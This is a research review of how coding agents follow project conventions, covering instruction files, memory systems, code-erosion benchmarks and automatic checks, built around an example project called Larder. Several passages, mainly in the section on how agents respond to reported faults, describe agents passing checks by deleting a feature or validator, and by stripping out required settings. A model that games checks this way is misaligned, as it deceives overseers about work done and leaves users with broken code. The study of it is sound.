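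*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote a scoring sheet for each task, covering conventions and readability as well as working code. A solution that breaks a rule the maintainer considers essential scores zero, even if it works. Cognition's leaderboard now uses version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, so the scores from June 2026 are out of date.

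One of its examples closely resembles Larder's logger rule. The task was to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line but sent the rest directly to standard error. The output is identical for now, so an ordinary test of it would pass. But if the team later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, only the first line of each of these warnings would go to the new place. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a condition for merging.

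FrontierCode gives every agent the project's testing and style guidelines, as an instruction file would. It therefore shows that agents break conventions even when given guidance, but not how much worse they would do without it.

*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) scored conventions separately in private company repositories. Its 43 tasks came from real product requirements and were much larger than those in the other experiments, with a median of 1,465 changed lines in the original solution. The quality scores didn't count toward the functional score. The table shows some of the results, out of 100.

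| Model and harness | Function | Conventions | Architecture | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenHands | 78.1 | 58.2 | 68.4 | 94.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 76.8 | 59.1 | 78.2 | 93.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, OpenHands | 66.7 | 52.5 | 62.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen Code | 65.7 | 59.5 | 67.9 | 95.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, OpenHands | 52.1 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 92.4 |

Qwen3.7-Max in Qwen Code scored about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on conventions but more than 10 points lower on function. Moving Qwen3.7-Max from OpenHands to Qwen Code raised its convention score by 7 points, while its functional score fell slightly. A team that chose an agent by functional score alone could miss a difference in how well the code fits the project. All the agents scored high on naming and much lower on other conventions, which is consistent with the SWE-CC finding that models already follow common style rules without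 reading them. The quality scores are less certain than the functional ones because the researchers checked only the functional verdicts against experts' judgments.

Liu and colleagues also gave Qwen3.7-Max extra written information about the repository on 28 of the tasks. Information matched to the task raised the functional score by 0.7 points, and long general engineering documents lowered it by 1.5. Each average had a standard error of about 5 points, so neither change means much. Like the experiments with instruction files, this comparison measured only function, so it can't show whether the extra text helped the model follow conventions.

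### Merged code as evidence

Counting how many of the agents' pull requests get merged in public projects doesn't show whether the code follows the conventions. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), developers merged 73.5% of the pull requests studied, including many that introduced new warnings from Pylint, a common linter.

A rejection is hard to interpret as well. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug fixes and often links the failure to merge to failing tests, incomplete fixes, or workflow and timing problems. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers gave breaking the contribution guidelines as one reason for rejection, but they closed most of the pull requests without comment.

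A controlled comparison would be more informative. Maintainers would review patches that agents wrote for the same tasks with and without an instruction file. The comparison would need to be large because reviewers' decisions vary so much. If maintainers accept half of the patches written without the file, detecting a rise to 60% would, by a standard calculation, take nearly 400 reviews in each condition, more than METR collected in total. Using the same tasks in both conditions could reduce that number, as could asking reviewers which conventions each patch breaks instead of only whether they would merge it.

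## Do conventions last across many sessions?

Between sessions, a convention survives only in files such as AGENTS.md, in memories that the harness stores, or in the code. Rules in files last well, but many of these files fill up with rules that nobody removes. Memories can carry a correction into later sessions, although agents don't always save or use them. The code keeps whatever earlier sessions left in it, including their mistakes.

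### How rules accumulate in instruction files

*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. A program split every version of each instruction file into single instructions and looked for the same or nearly the same text in the next version. An instruction without a match counted as removed. In a hand-checked sample, all of the program's matches were correct, and it found 93% of the true matches.

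About half of the instructions were still in place when the recorded history ended. Another 34% disappeared in mass rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. Only 16% disappeared one at a time.

The average file more than tripled its number of instructions, but much of that growth came from a minority of fast-growing files. The median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, and the number of instructions fell in 27% of repositories. The median file ended with 39 instructions, and one file in ten had more than about 130.

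Teams seldom delete an instruction that has been in the file for a while. In Chakrabarti's fitted model, the chance that someone deletes a given instruction is just under 6% at the next change to the file, and it halves about every three changes after that. Multiplying the chances of surviving each change (0.942 × 0.954 × 0.963 and so on) gives an estimated 74.5% of instructions that would never be deleted individually, however long the file existed. This is an extrapolation, since many of the files had only a few versions.

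Chakrabarti's explanation is that a team sees failures but can't see which rules have become unnecessary. When an agent uses `print` instead of the logger, someone notices and adds a rule. If a newer model would use the logger without the rule, nothing fails, so nobody has a reason to delete it.

It is also hard to test whether a rule is still needed, because rules overlap. Suppose Larder's file says both "Use the project's logger" and "Never call `print`". Deleting either one may change nothing, so both look unnecessary, but deleting both could bring the `print` calls back. Testing every combination of 39 rules would take about 550 billion trials. Someone who remembers why the team added a rule can skip most of this testing, but people forget or leave the team.

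Two findings fit this explanation. Older rules are less likely to be deleted than newer ones, whereas they would be more likely to go if teams mainly deleted rules for being out of date. People also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. A simpler possibility is that teams remove bad rules early and keep the good ones. Chakrabarti rejects this because a model based on it fitted the data much worse, but the two models came fairly close with a second fitting method. Forgotten reasons are therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the growth.

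The evidence doesn't support Chakrabarti's further claim that files grow until agents stop working. Of about 1,000 messages attached to mass rewrites, 5% described the file as too long and none described it as no longer working. McMillan found no detectable effect of length alone in files of up to 500 lines. The content of the extra text probably matters more, since it may include an outdated command, a contradiction or an unnecessary test run.

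### Common mistakes in instruction files

dos Santos and colleagues compiled six common mistakes from 14 articles and guides, then looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. They found two of the mistakes by counting lines and commits. For the other four, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite searched the files and a researcher reviewed its findings.

| Mistake | Files flagged | Confirmed on review |
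|---|---|---|
| Repeats rules that linters or formatters normally enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 | Simple count |
| Includes instructions for rare tasks, which belong in a skill | 35 | 29 |
| Contradicts itself | 28 | 16 |
| Has not changed since its first commit | 24 | Simple count |
| Points to another document without explaining what it is for | 16 | 14 |

The review removed false alarms but could not find mistakes the model missed, so the true numbers may be higher. But the figure for linter rules could be too high, because the model had only the instruction file and not the project's linter settings.

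Contradictions are the most serious of these mistakes, since an agent can't follow both instructions. One project's file had an instruction to put components in `packages/ui/components` and, further down, another to create them in `packages/components`. Of the 16 files with a confirmed contradiction, 13 had at least 200 lines. Longer files have more room for contradictions, so a team with a long file has good reason to check it for them, even if the length itself does no harm.

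The 24 unchanged files show the opposite kind of neglect. All of those projects have had other commits since the file was created, and two have had more than 1,500. An unchanged file can still be accurate, but it contains none of the corrections the team has made since.

### Recording why a rule exists

Chakrabarti proposed recording the reason for each rule in a comment that only the instruction file's maintainers see, and tested this with agents as the maintainers. Each agent had to work out two or three hidden requirements for a writing task by adding and deleting instructions, with only vague complaints as feedback, such as "the response's word count is off". After 51 rounds, instruction lists with comments were 1.4% longer than the reference list, while those without comments were 211% longer. But the comments did not make the lists more effective. Both kinds met only 44% of the requirements,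 compared with about 86% for the reference list.

A second experiment used instruction files from 11 real cases. A model reconstructed the reasons for each file's rules from the project's history, and an agent used those reasons to prune the file.

| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed in test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the project's own rewrite | 111 | 42.1% |
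| After the project's own rewrite | 27 | 37.5% |
| Pruned by an agent without comments | 105 | 37.6% |
| Pruned by an agent with comments | 92 | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement in the paper's abstract compares the last row with the project's own rewrite. Compared with leaving the file alone, pruning with comments gained only 2.1 percentage points. Still, it shortened the file without lowering adherence, whereas the mass rewrites seem to have removed rules that teams still needed. In the wider data, 60% of the rules that teams added back had been removed by a mass rewrite.

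Claude Code already supports such comments. Anthropic explains that the harness removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before loading it, so they take up no room in the context window. Larder's team could write:

A team could record the rule "Use the project's logger, not `print`" with a comment giving its history. The comment could say that the rule was added after a failed import went unnoticed because the error was only printed, and that it should be removed if the server starts collecting printed output.

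An agent that opens the file to tidy it will see the comment. But a reason that helps the agent decide when a rule applies, as with the changelog rule, should stay in the visible text.

Claude Code also has a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that looks for contradictions, references to missing files and commands, and instructions written for older models. It proposes edits and makes them only if the user agrees. This kind of audit can find incorrect rules, but correct rules that have become unnecessary will be harder to detect.

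### From a review comment to a stored memory

Many corrections never reach an instruction file. Suppose Larder has no written rule about logging. On Monday, a reviewer comments on the expiring-stock page: "Use the logger here, not `print`." The developer passes this to her agent, which fixes the page. Whether the agent uses the logger on Tuesday may depend on the harness's memory system.

In Claude Code, the model decides whether the correction is worth saving. If so, it saves a short note of the type "feedback" in a folder on the developer's computer and adds a line to an index called MEMORY.md. On Tuesday, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the index, whichever is less, and the model can open the full note if it looks relevant. Anthropic says that the model skips anything it can work out from the code, so it might not save a note about a visible logging convention. The developer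 can make saving more likely by asking the agent to remember the rule.

When a developer corrects a coding agent and it saves the correction in its notes, her colleagues won't benefit, because these notes stay on one computer. To share the correction, she has to tell the agent to add it to CLAUDE.md and then commit the file.

GitHub Copilot shares its memories across a repository. GitHub (2026) gives an example much like Larder's, in which the code review agent learns a logging format from one pull request and the coding agent later uses it in a new service. For Larder, the memory would contain the fact ("application code uses the project's logger"), the reason, and citations to lines of code that show the convention. When a session starts, the harness adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the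 lines still support the memory, the agent can save it again to renew its date. If they contradict it, the agent should save a corrected version.

| | Claude Code | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits from a note about the project | One developer on one computer | Anyone with Copilot Memory working in the repository |
| Help in spotting an outdated note | The date of the last change | Citations that the agent checks against the current code |
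| When a note disappears | When the developer or the model deletes it | After 28 days without use, or when a repository owner deletes it |

The 28-day limit described in GitHub's documentation clears out old facts but could also delete a valid convention that rarely comes up. If Larder publishes a release every two months, a memory about how to write the release notes would expire between releases.

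Checking a memory against the code can also fail when the code doesn't yet follow the convention. Halfway through Larder's migration to the storage layer, a memory that only `storage/` may query the database is correct, but half of the pages contradict it. An agent that checks those pages could replace the memory with a description of the old pattern, so a team in the middle of a migration should put the rule in an instruction file. GitHub tested a different problem by planting false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or missing lines. The agents detected them in every test case.

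Not every team has these features. Copilot Memory has been on by default for individual subscribers since March 2026, but companies have to turn it on (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which examined the source code of coding agents, found that Codex CLI extracted memories in the background, while OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent kept none between sessions.

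### Do stored memories help?

A memory can supply a fact that an agent couldn't otherwise know. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) tested this in a project with two login modules that looked equally suitable, only one of which the team had approved. One session recorded the decision, and a later session had to choose a module. Agents with the memory always chose the approved module, while agents without it called the choice a tie and always picked the wrong one. The result was the same for a strong model and a small one, though there were only five runs for each.

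In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), agents almost never saved or looked up memories on their own. Across five runs, they saved at most one note per run, even though their instructions mentioned memory 32 times. In another run, the agent had four relevant notes available but didn't look at them in 114 turns. Agents did use notes that the harness had put in their context. Claude Code and Copilot both load some memory text automatically, which should help with retrieval, but the agent still has to save the right note first.

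GitHub reports that in a randomized comparison, developers merged 90% of its coding agent's pull requests when the agent had memory and 83% when it didn't. This is the best evidence that memory helps in ordinary work, but it comes from the company that makes the agent, and merge rates don't show whether the agent followed more conventions.

Independent tests have been less encouraging. *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, work through earlier tasks from a project before attempting a new one. Chen and colleagues selected 133 new tasks that the agent had usually failed without memory. When the earlier tasks were relevant, a memory system called A-Mem raised the success rate from 35.3% to 40.4%. Improvements on some tasks added 11.4 points, but worse results on others took away 6.3. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to agents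 reusing a memory without checking that it applied to the new task.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tested agents on 111 tasks for which a trial with another model had confirmed that the project's history contained something useful. Even so, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system, agents did no better with memory than without it. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The memory systems apparently failed to give agents the useful experience in the history.

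Both benchmarks score only whether the code works, not whether it follows conventions. They also tested separate memory systems, not the ones built into Claude Code and Copilot. MemoryCode, a 2025 benchmark described in *Always-On Agents* (2026), is more relevant because it tests whether models apply coding instructions from earlier sessions, but its sessions are artificial. Agents can also break conventions they have access to, as those in *TellOnce* often did with saved preferences that were in their prompt.

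### What happens to the code over many tasks

If nobody records a correction, the next session has only the code to learn from. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied how code changes when agents repeatedly extend their own work. An agent writes a small program from scratch, then adds features over three to eight steps. Each step is a new session that starts with the existing code and a new specification, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the code's structure and has to build on it in later steps.

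The researchers measured two things after each step. *Verbosity* is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. *Erosion* is the share of the program's complexity that sits in overly complex functions. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of separate paths through a function, so each added condition raises it. Erosion is the share of all functions' total weight that comes from functions with complexity above 10.

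Suppose Larder's import script has one main function with complexity 12 and 100 lines, which gives it a weight of 12 × √100 = 120. Two helper functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines weigh 20 each. Erosion is 120/160, or 75%. An agent then adds a supplier. If it puts more conditions in the main function, raising it to complexity 15 and 144 lines, erosion rises to 180/220, or 82%. If it writes a separate function with complexity 3 and 36 lines, erosion falls to 120/178, or 67%.

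Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. Duplication almost doubled on average, while wasteful patterns hardly became more common. The agents' line-by-line habits were therefore fairly stable, but they kept repeating code instead of reorganizing it.

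Code written by people also erodes, but less often. Erosion rose over time in 53% of 473 Python repositories. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that agents' code erodes about five times as fast per step, but the steps aren't equivalent, because a benchmark step adds a whole feature to a small program, while a commit may change a few lines in a large one.

Telling agents to avoid such code made their code better from the start but mostly didn't stop its quality from declining. With a prompt listing patterns to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 49% to 21% and its verbosity from 32% to 21%. The share of steps in which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. A general rule such as "avoid duplication" in Larder's instruction file might likewise make code cleaner at first without keeping it clean.

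Newer models write less repetitive code, but their functions aren't consistently simpler. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra at high effort averages 16% verbosity and 56% erosion, compared with 48% and 76% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Sol, at the same effort as Astra, averages 75% erosion. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse with each step. It also doesn't label which prompt each run used, though the prompts differ.

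### Does this amount to broken conventions?

*SlopCodeBench* includes no team rules, so it measures the general state of the code rather than adherence. An agent could follow a rule to use the logger in every function while the functions grow longer. Erosion is also an imperfect measure of structure. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compared two architectures over repeated changes by agents, and the erosion scores went in the opposite direction from its other results.

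Patel, Hou and colleagues (*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, 2026) tested whether agent-written code makes the next task harder than human-written code does. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent rewrite them. An agent running the same model then worked on a real issue twice, once with the original human-written functions and once with the agent's versions, both of which passed the existing tests.

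In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer issues when building on agent-written code, with drops of up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025 or soon after.

Standard complexity measures generally didn't explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its input and handled errors were better predictors. Projects often have unwritten conventions in these areas, so broken conventions may have caused some of the failures, although Patel and colleagues didn't test for that.

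Studies of whole projects have had mixed results on whether agents make the code worse. Ghimire and Damian cite work by Larsen and Moghaddam that found no change in the number of architectural problems after Java projects adopted agents. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites a 2025 study by He et al. (not the RepoNorm or SWE-Gate teams) in which projects that adopted Cursor had lasting increases of 30% in code-checker warnings and 42% in a measure of how hard the code is to follow. Both results may be right, since individual functions can become more complicated while the overall architecture stays the same.

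### How one deviation becomes an example

A broken convention can spread because later sessions treat it as part of the project's existing code. Suppose Larder has three similar pages in `web/` that all use the storage layer, but the storage rule isn't written down. On Monday, an agent rewrites one of them with a direct database query. The page works, the reviewer misses the query, and the team merges the change. On Tuesday, a new session opens the three pages before writing a fourth, with nothing to indicate that the direct query was a mistake.

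Based on Zhu and colleagues' experiment with new endpoints, if one of three closely related files breaks a convention, the chance that the model will break it too is somewhere between a fifth and a half. That chance is probably higher when the deviation matches what the model would do by default.

If the fourth page also queries the database directly, the next session has two good examples and two bad ones. The direct queries look more deliberate because they appear in more than one place. A memory system could store them as a fact about the project, citing both pages. The citations would pass the check, since the code does contain the queries.

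A written rule interrupts this process, since agents mostly follow the instruction file when it conflicts with the code. If a convention isn't written down, the best time to correct a deviation is before the team merges it. After the merge, the team has to fix the code as well as write down the rule, because an agent that misses the rule could still copy the bad code.

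## Which conventions can be turned into automatic checks?

Rules about the text of the code, or about which files may import which others, convert well into automatic checks. Rules that depend on meaning can be checked only in part, and many rules about how to work can't be checked at all because they leave nothing for a program to examine.

Unlike an instruction, which changes what the model is likely to write, a check examines the code it wrote, so it works even if the agent has lost the rule in compaction. Larder's logger check would work as well on the thirtieth file of a session as on the first. But it finds only the violations its author anticipated, and the agent still has to fix them properly.

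### When checks run

| Check | When it acts | What the agent sees | How the fault gets fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatter | After an edit or before a commit | Usually nothing | The program rewrites the layout itself |
| Linter | Whenever the agent or a hook runs it | The file, the line and the rule | The agent edits the line |
| Architecture test | With the project's other tests | A failed test that names the forbidden import | The agent moves the code |
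| Hook | At a fixed point in the session, such as after each edit | Any message the hook's program returns | The agent acts on the message before it continues |
| Merge check | After the agent proposes the change | Nothing, unless it fetches the result or someone passes it on | The agent or a person revises the proposal |

An architecture test looks like any other test but checks the code's structure instead of its behavior. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) lists ArchUnit as one tool for writing them. Few teams use such tools, and Ghimire and Damian cite research in which teams rarely fixed the violations the tools found. Still, a check that runs on every proposed change can catch violations before each release.

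A hook can run any of these programs. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* gives the example of running Prettier, a formatter, on each file that Claude Code edits. When the formatter succeeds, the harness adds nothing to the conversation.

A linter hook needs more care, because the agent has to see the result. Every program ends with an exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, if a hook exits with code 2 after an edit, the harness passes the error text to the model. But most programs exit with code 1 when they fail, and Claude Code treats that as a problem with the hook and carries on. If a team runs a linter directly as a hook, it could therefore check every edit without the agent ever seeing what it found.

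Hooks that run when the agent uses its editing tools miss files that it changes with a shell command. Anthropic suggests adding a hook that scans all changed files at the end of the turn and can make the agent keep working. If that hook crashes, though, the agent finishes anyway. Colleagues who use other harnesses may not have the hook, so the same checks should run before code is merged.

### Larder's three rules as checks

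The logger rule is the easiest:

```
for each function call on a line the agent added:
    if it calls print():
        report the file and line
        advise: "Use the project's logger instead."
```

The check looks for function calls because a plain text search would also flag the word "print" in a comment. It covers only added lines so that the agent isn't faulted for the old import script's `print` calls. This rule suits an automatic check because instructions about logging seem to work poorly. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026), which covers 4,550 pull requests, found that agents ignored explicit logging instructions 67% of the time and suggests linters as a remedy.

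The storage rule requires an analysis of imports:

```
forbidden = the database library, storage/connection.py
for each file outside storage/:
    for each module it imports, under any name:
        if the module is forbidden and the file is not an exception:
            report the file and the import
            advise: "Put the query in a storage/ function and call that."
```

Halfway through Larder's migration, the list of exceptions would contain the three pages that still query the database directly. The team could also make the check fail when a listed page no longer needs its exception, so that the list shrinks as the work proceeds. If `storage/` has a function that runs any query it receives, the check would miss a page that writes its own query and passes it to that function, because the page needs no forbidden import.

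The changelog check is short but weak:

```
if the change edits a file in web/ and adds no line to CHANGELOG.md:
    advise: "Add an entry that tells users what changed."
```

The check requires an entry when an agent only renames a variable in `web/`, but misses a change in `storage/` that alters which stock counts as expiring. Dang and colleagues faced the same problem in SWE-CC, so they reviewed the condition that triggers each rule separately from the compliance test.

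Suppose the agent writes the page of expiring stock as before, with a `print` call and a direct query. The logger hook reports the call right after the edit, and the agent replaces it. When the agent tries to finish, a second hook reports the query and the missing changelog entry. The agent moves the query into `storage/` and adds "Various improvements" to the changelog. All three checks pass, but the users still don't know the page exists.

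Once a check for indentation works, the team can drop the indentation rule from the instruction file, as dos Santos and colleagues advise. The storage rule, which says where queries go, is probably worth keeping there, because moving a finished query takes more work than putting it in the right place at first.

### Generating checks from an instruction file

Writing checks by hand takes time. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that generates them from a project's instruction file. The tool first uses the file's headings to determine where each rule applies. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests. A model then sorts the rules into four kinds, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 writes the checks. Developers can read and edit the checks before using them.

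Sharma generated 788 checks for 12 open-source Python projects:

| Kind of rule | Checks | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 296 | A small program intercepts the command and blocks it if it breaks a rule |
| Code patterns | 241 | A parser finds the pattern and reports its line |
| Architecture | 158 | A program examines file locations and a graph of the imports |
| Design principles | 93 | A language model reads the change and gives a warning |

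The test used all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. A model wrote an instruction file for each project from its contribution guide, linter settings and similar sources. An agent running GPT-5.2 in OpenCode then attempted every task under three conditions: with the instruction file alone, with the file plus feedback from ContextCov, and with the file plus feedback from a reviewing model, Claude Opus 4.5. Both kinds of feedback were limited to five rounds.

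With ContextCov, 88.3% of the final changes had no violations, compared with 67.0% with the file alone. However, the agent using ContextCov had up to five chances to pass the same checks that Sharma used to score all the changes. If ContextCov's check for a rule was wrong, a change that passed it would still count as following the rule.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) shows that passing automatic checks can be a misleading measure of improvement. The models received warnings from code analyzers as feedback. On one benchmark, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate judge confirmed a significant security gain in only 2. ContextCov's 21-point gain therefore probably overstates the improvement in following what the project's documents require.

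Sharma reports that only 50.3% of the changes were free of violations after feedback from the reviewing model, and concludes that this feedback made things worse. That figure may be an error, because the paper gives identical results for these changes (151 of 300 clean, with an average of 1.01 violations) whether they were assessed by ContextCov's checks or by the reviewing model. The two methods' results differ widely for the other changes, so one set of results may have been copied into the wrong place.

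The agent fixed 57.3% of the bugs with ContextCov and 53.0% with the file alone, although this difference would not be significant after correcting for the paper's three comparisons. The average task took about 29% longer with ContextCov, and the agent used all five rounds of feedback in 10% of tasks. All the violations that remained at the end concerned code patterns.

### How agents respond to a reported fault

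In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects, mostly violations of a project's own rules, in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Claude Code either reviewed each pull request alone or received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Each finding gave the location of a violation and the goal of the repair, but not the solution. Wynter used a separate program to score the repairs, although the same team wrote it.

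A repair counted only if the code compiled and kept the new feature. Each percentage below is based on 125 runs. The last three columns give the number of runs in which the agent removed the feature, usually by deleting a file.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with checker | Removed feature: alone | With checker | With checker, deletion warning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 7 | 19 |
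| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 2 | 29 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 0 | 17 |

Without help, the models repaired nearly all the defects that were visible from the code alone. The gains came from project-specific rules, which suggests that the agents could usually fix a violation once they knew about it. The test was close to a best case, because the checker had each project's rules and found at least part of every defect. The agents that received the checker's findings also had different instructions and could take a second session. Wynter works for the checker's maker.

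Removing the feature is the clearest example of an agent passing a check without serving its purpose. The checker could detect a missing file and tell the agent to restore the feature, which largely solved the problem. But in 21 Python repairs, including some made with the checker, the agent kept the file and deleted only the validator (a function that rejects bad data) whose import broke a layering rule. An agent in Larder could pass the logger check by deleting a message instead of logging it. Functional tests would catch some of these repairs, so a team needs them alongside its convention checks.

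An incomplete report from a checker can also mislead an agent. In one pull request, four function calls were broken but the checker reported only one. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed only that call in four of five runs, although it fixed all four calls in every run without the checker. The larger models fixed all four with or without the checker.

Teams that use general-purpose tools still need to write down their project's rules. Together, nine free tools with no project-specific rules found only 8 of the 31 defects. Several of these tools accept custom rules, but someone has to write them.

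### OpenAI's account of building with checks

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built an internal product with Codex and wrote none of the code by hand. Five months after it began in August 2025, the project had about a million lines of code and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and the team later grew to seven.

The team started with one large AGENTS.md. Lopopolo writes that it took up context needed for the task and quickly went out of date, but gives no measurements. McMillan's results can't confirm or refute this, because OpenAI's file may have been much longer than 500 lines. The team replaced it with a table of contents of about 100 lines for a `docs/` folder, which holds design documents, plans, product specifications and a list of known technical debt. Linters check that these documents are up to date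 and link to one another, and an agent regularly looks for outdated passages and proposes corrections.

The team turned its architectural rules into automatic checks. It divided each part of the product into the layers Types, Config, Repo, Service, Runtime and UI, and dependencies between them may run in only one direction. Features that many parts share, such as sign-in, have to enter through a single interface called Providers. Custom linters, which Codex wrote, and structural tests reject code that breaks these rules. Other linters enforce naming, file size and a standard format for log messages. Because the linters are custom, the team could put repair instructions in their error messages, so the agent is told how to fix the code when it breaks a rule. When a written rule didn't work well enough, the team turned it into code.

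These checks alone did not keep the code tidy. The team spent every Friday cleaning up agents' poor code until it set up background agents to find deviations from its principles and propose small corrections. It also kept few checks that block a merge, because its agents could correct mistakes afterwards with little effort. That may suit an internal product whose agents constantly repair the code, but it would be riskier for Larder, where the next session could copy a bad page before anyone fixes it.

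The account is a company's description of its own product, not a controlled test. It doesn't report how often agents broke rules before and after the team added linters. The team also started with an empty project, so it could design the code around its checks. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know how well the architecture will hold up over several years.

### False alarms

A check can also report a violation where there is none. When Sharma ran ContextCov's checks on the projects' existing code, they reported 5,435 possible violations. People reviewed a sample of 384 and judged about one in six to be false alarms. Some false alarms occur because ContextCov is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly. For example, it turns "Use pnpm" into a ban on three other package managers throughout the project, even if the team meant only one folder.

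Agents don't reliably ignore false alarms. In some of Lunghi and colleagues' tasks, a server had to accept connections from outside its own machine, but the analyzer flagged the line that allowed this. Despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, usually making the application unreachable. The models were two older Qwen models and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, so stronger ones may handle such conflicts better.

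A team can catch many false alarms by testing a check before using it. *TellOnce* does this automatically. One model writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it, and another labels them without seeing the expected answers. The check is used only if the labels match the expected answers and the check gives the right result on every example. For Larder's logger check, the examples might include a tool whose purpose is to print a report to the screen.

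### Rules that need judgment

A simple program can't check whether a changelog entry is useful or a function's name is clear. A language model can check such rules, but its results are less predictable. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) tested how well models detect violations of documented design decisions from 109 open-source projects. The best models were more than 90% accurate overall. They did well when a decision was explicit and visible in the code, but struggled when it was implicit or involved several modules. They also had trouble distinguishing a violation from a lack of evidence.

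Larder's team could ask a second model to compare each changelog entry with the change and flag entries that don't tell users anything. Claude Code supports hooks that use a model, but this task would need the kind that can open files, which is still experimental. ContextCov only gives a warning when a model makes the judgment, which is sensible because a wrong verdict then doesn't block good work. If *TellOnce* can't produce a reliable check for a clear rule, it keeps the rule as ordinary guidance. It doesn't use rules whose meaning is unclear.

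### Rules about how to work

Zarzycki found rules about workflow in 85.4% of repositories with instruction files, and rules about the agent's own behavior in 79.3%. Many of these rules leave no trace in the code, which is one reason Voria and colleagues could check so few of the instructions they collected.

Some of these rules concern commands, which the harness can observe during the session. ContextCov can block a forbidden command before it runs. A required command is harder to check because the agent could still run it at any time before finishing, so the check has to examine the session record at the end.

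Checking the result is often easier than checking that the agent followed the rule. Larder's team can run the linter itself on every proposed change instead of verifying that the agent ran it before committing. "Ask before changing the database schema" can become a requirement that a named person approve any change to the schema files before the merge. This catches a schema change that nobody discussed, but only after the agent has done the work. Other rules have no such substitute. If the team asks agents to consider two designs before choosing one, an agent can write a paragraph about a second design after it has finished the first, and a program that looks for the paragraph will accept it.
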